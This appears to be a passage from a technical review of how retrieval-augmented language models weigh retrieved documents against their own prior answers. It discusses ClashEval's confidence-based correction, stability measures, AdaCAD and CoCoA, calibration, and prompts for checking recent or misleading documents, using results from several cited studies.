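The third row of the table shows how this could change the answer. Before reading the document, the model favored its own answer over the nearby value by 0.95/0.0025 = 380 to 1. The document favors its value by 0.9/(0.1 × 0.05) = 180 to 1. A rational reasoner would still prefer its own answer, by 380/180 ≈ 2.1 to 1. But if the model underweights its prior confidence, with a weight of 0.4, the original odds shrink to 380^0.4 ≈ 10.8 to 1 and the document's value wins by 180/10.8 ≈ 17 to 1.

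The weights were lower when the proposed answer appeared to come from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). Models were also more likely to accept errors they tended to make themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Models may therefore be less likely to reject a document that repeats a popular misconception than one with an unusual error of the same size.

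Asking the model to check the proposed answer may not help. Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, the models they tested adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked only to judge them. This is a reason to let a separate program choose between the model's own answer and the proposed one.

### ClashEval's correction

Wu and colleagues tested a simple program of this kind. It runs the model with and without the document, computes the average token probability of each reply, and keeps the reply with the higher score. A refined version compares percentiles instead of raw scores. The table shows the results on conflicts in which exactly one source was right:

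| Model | Accuracy: uncorrected | Accuracy: raw scores | Accuracy: percentiles | Prior bias: uncorrected | Prior bias: raw scores | Prior bias: percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 18.8% |

With percentiles, GPT-4o followed a wrong document less often but kept its own wrong answer more often. Its context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7% on the paper's scale, which halves the rates. Its prior bias rose from about 4% to 17% of the conflicts in which only the document was right.

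When Wu and colleagues replaced replies with prior answers at random until prior bias reached 8.5%, accuracy was 57.5%, lower than with no correction. The token probabilities therefore carried information about which answer was right, and the gain did not come merely from using the prior answer more often.

Percentiles help because the two kinds of score have different distributions. Scores for replies without a document were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those for replies with a document were heavily skewed. A model that can copy an answer from the prompt will probably give it a high score whether or not it is true. If a prior answer scores 0.85 and the reply with the document scores 0.97, the raw comparison favors the document. But if 0.85 is higher than 80% of the model's scores without documents and 0.97 is higher than only 40% of its scores with them, the percentile comparison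 favors the prior answer.

Ranking the scores also tends to favor the prior answer in about half the comparisons, however reliable the documents are, because each set of percentiles runs from 0 to 100. This suits ClashEval's accuracy measure well, since the prior answer was right in exactly half the conflicts.

The correction could make a retrieval system less accurate if most of its documents are correct. If only 10% of conflicts involved a false document, the correction would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to somewhere between 73% and 81%. It would start to help only once the share of conflicts involving a false document passed a threshold somewhere between 17% and 28%. These estimates are ranges because the published rates do not show how GPT-4o's remaining errors split between the two kinds of conflict.

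### What happens when the model is confidently wrong

Llama 3 was often confidently wrong in ClashEval. With the percentile correction, it kept its wrong answer in about 38% of the conflicts in which the document was right, more than twice GPT-4o's rate. Percentiles cannot correct for this kind of overconfidence because they only rank a model's answers against each other. Raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranks unchanged, and half of a model's answers would still rank in the top half even if most of them were wrong.

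Pooling questions from different subjects could cause further errors, because GPT-4o's confidence was low for Olympic records and high for names. If all the answers were ranked together by confidence, many correct answers about Olympic records would fall below incorrect answers about names.

Training may partly explain why confidence scores are unreliable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, concentrates probability on the highest-reward replies, even when others earn almost as much. Training on example replies instead encourages probabilities that match how often answers occur. When they added training on example replies to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

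A model's confidence can also help decide whether to retrieve a document at all. On a set of trivia questions, retrieving only when the model lacked confidence gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals. This saves money and avoids some conflicts, but a model that is confident and wrong would never receive the document that could correct it.

### Stability as a substitute for confidence

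ClashEval's correction did less well when Sun and colleagues applied a version of it to fact-checking. The average of its accuracy with true evidence and its accuracy with false evidence was 54.3% for GPT-4o mini, 51.1% for Phi-4 and 50.5% for Mistral-7B. A model that always copied the evidence would score 50%.

Their own method compares how much the model's verdict varies over repeated runs. It samples the probability of "True" five times with the evidence and five times without, and computes for each set

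instability = entropy of the average probability − average entropy of the probabilities

If two runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each run has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and subtracting this from 1 gives an instability of 0.53 bits. The program keeps the model's own verdict only if it is more stable than the verdict the model gives with evidence, by a margin of about 0.06 to 0.08.

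This method scored 61.3%, 58.0% and 57.1% on the same three models and required ten model calls per claim. For Phi-4, asking the model to judge the evidence directly did better, at 59.6%. Stability is different from confidence. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.5 in every run has an instability of zero, even though that probability shows no confidence either way. Like semantic entropy, the measure misses mistakes that a model makes consistently.

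### The missing estimate of how often documents are right

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can work well everywhere, because the best rule depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose a rule's score is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, and it scores 70 on true documents and −60 on false ones. Its overall score is 57 when 90% of the documents are true, but only 5 when half are. A system that tracks the share of true documents can switch to a better rule when that share changes.

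The size of a disagreement between a model and its context doesn't show which of them is right. A method called AdaCAD pushes the model's reply toward the context more strongly when the token probabilities with and without the context differ more. With false contexts, its average weight was 0.375 when Llama-3.1-8B could answer the question correctly alone and 0.367 when it could not. On questions that the model could answer alone, AdaCAD gave wrong answers to 69.7% of prompts with a false context, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

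*CoCoA* (2025) addresses part of this problem by also comparing how certain the two distributions are. It blends them token by token:

blended probability ∝ (probability without context)^(1 − λ) × (probability with context)^λ

Suppose a model gives 20 mg a probability of 0.8 without the document and 0.1 with it, and the rest goes to 45 mg. Then λ = 0.5 gives 45 mg a probability of 0.6. Lowering λ to 0.25 reduces this to 0.38, which makes 20 mg the more likely answer. Basing λ partly on the model's certainty can help the method decide whether to favor the document or the model's prior answer, but the method can still choose wrongly when the model is confident and wrong.

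Pham Van and Tran's own system first has the model write down relevant facts six times, treating those that recur as more reliable. A small trained program assigns each fact a confidence, the model drafts an answer from both sources, and another program estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be right. The operator states the expected share π of correct contexts, and the system adjusts the log-odds of answers taken from the context:

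new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(π) − logit(0.25)

Here logit(π) is the logarithm of π/(1 − π), and 0.25 is the share in the training data. An answer's probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.98 if the operator expected 90% of contexts to be right, and fall to 0.33 if they expected only 10%. The system answers only if the best candidate's probability exceeds 0.5.

On questions built from Wikidata, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. It took 5.2 and 6.3 seconds per question. Removing the five repeated runs reduced the times to 3.7 and 5.3 seconds and the scores to 41.6 and 31.7.

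The results on ClashEval were weaker. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 11.1 points better than an ordinary prompt, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions scored −9.5. The system's confidence estimates did not transfer to the new questions. It assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The system also scored lower than an ordinary prompt on questions about housing law, by 2.0 to 11.4 points with Qwen, because the model's own knowledge was too limited to help.

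In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead give the model a signal of whether it could answer without the document, along with measures of how well the document matches the question and the facts. They report that misleading contexts then overrode the model 29.3 percentage points less often, while the method added only 0.3% more parameters. But when Pham Van and Tran ran the method with Llama on ClashEval, it scored about 14 points below an ordinary prompt. Any system that learns when to trust a model may need to be tested again on each new kind of question.

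### Following newer documents by default

A model has the strongest reason to give way when the document reports something that happened after the model's training ended. The model may still be highly confident in the older information, but that confidence does not reflect what has changed since.

In the World Cup example, suppose a model gives Argentina a probability of 0.95 of being world champions and Spain 0.0025. With r = 0.9 and e = 0.03, a report of a Spanish victory has only a 43% chance of being true. If the model takes into account that another tournament has taken place, it might give Spain a probability of 0.12 before reading the report, and the same report would then have a 98% chance of being true.

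Models do not reliably make this adjustment. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that were newer than the models' training data, keeping those that the models judged wrongly without evidence. With accurate evidence in the prompt, Llama 3 8B remained wrong on only 2.7% and Qwen3-32B on 11.5%. The other five models remained wrong on 43% to 75%. All the claims were true, so the test favored models that accept everything, but it shows how many errors a model can make by resisting new information.

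Telling models to check a newer document can also do more harm than good. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told models to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline. The table shows how this changed the results for events after training, in percentage points:

| Model | Adopted a false passage's answer | Answered correctly with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.0 | −19.5 |
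| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −10.7 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 | −19.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.7 | −8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| o4-mini | +13.7 | −2.5 |

Five of the six models adopted fewer false answers, but each lost more correct answers than it avoided false ones. If a lost correct answer counts as much as an avoided false one, the check would have helped Claude only when more than about 59% of passages were false. But a false medical answer may do much more harm than a refusal, in which case a check could be worthwhile even when fewer passages are false.

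Following the source by default can be reasonable even if it sometimes makes mistakes. For a source that is right 80% of the time and nearly right the rest of the time, Kawada and Kellis estimate that always consulting it would lower their models' accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with choosing case by case, while never consulting it would lower accuracy by 18 to 35 points. These estimates come from arithmetic problems of intermediate difficulty for each model, so they may not hold for news or medicine.

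The default should depend on whether the fact could have changed, as well as on the document's date. A web page written yesterday has no special authority on who won the 1998 World Cup, so a model's prior answer is still useful evidence. For events before the end of training, Lai and Huang found that warning models about misleading passages and giving priority to their own knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers that the checking prompt had displaced. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

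A model that follows documents by default has little protection against forged reports of recent events, because it has no knowledge of the events to compare with the reports. The operator therefore has to choose reliable sources or compare independent ones. If several sites have copied the same false report, their agreement is almost no evidence that the report is true.
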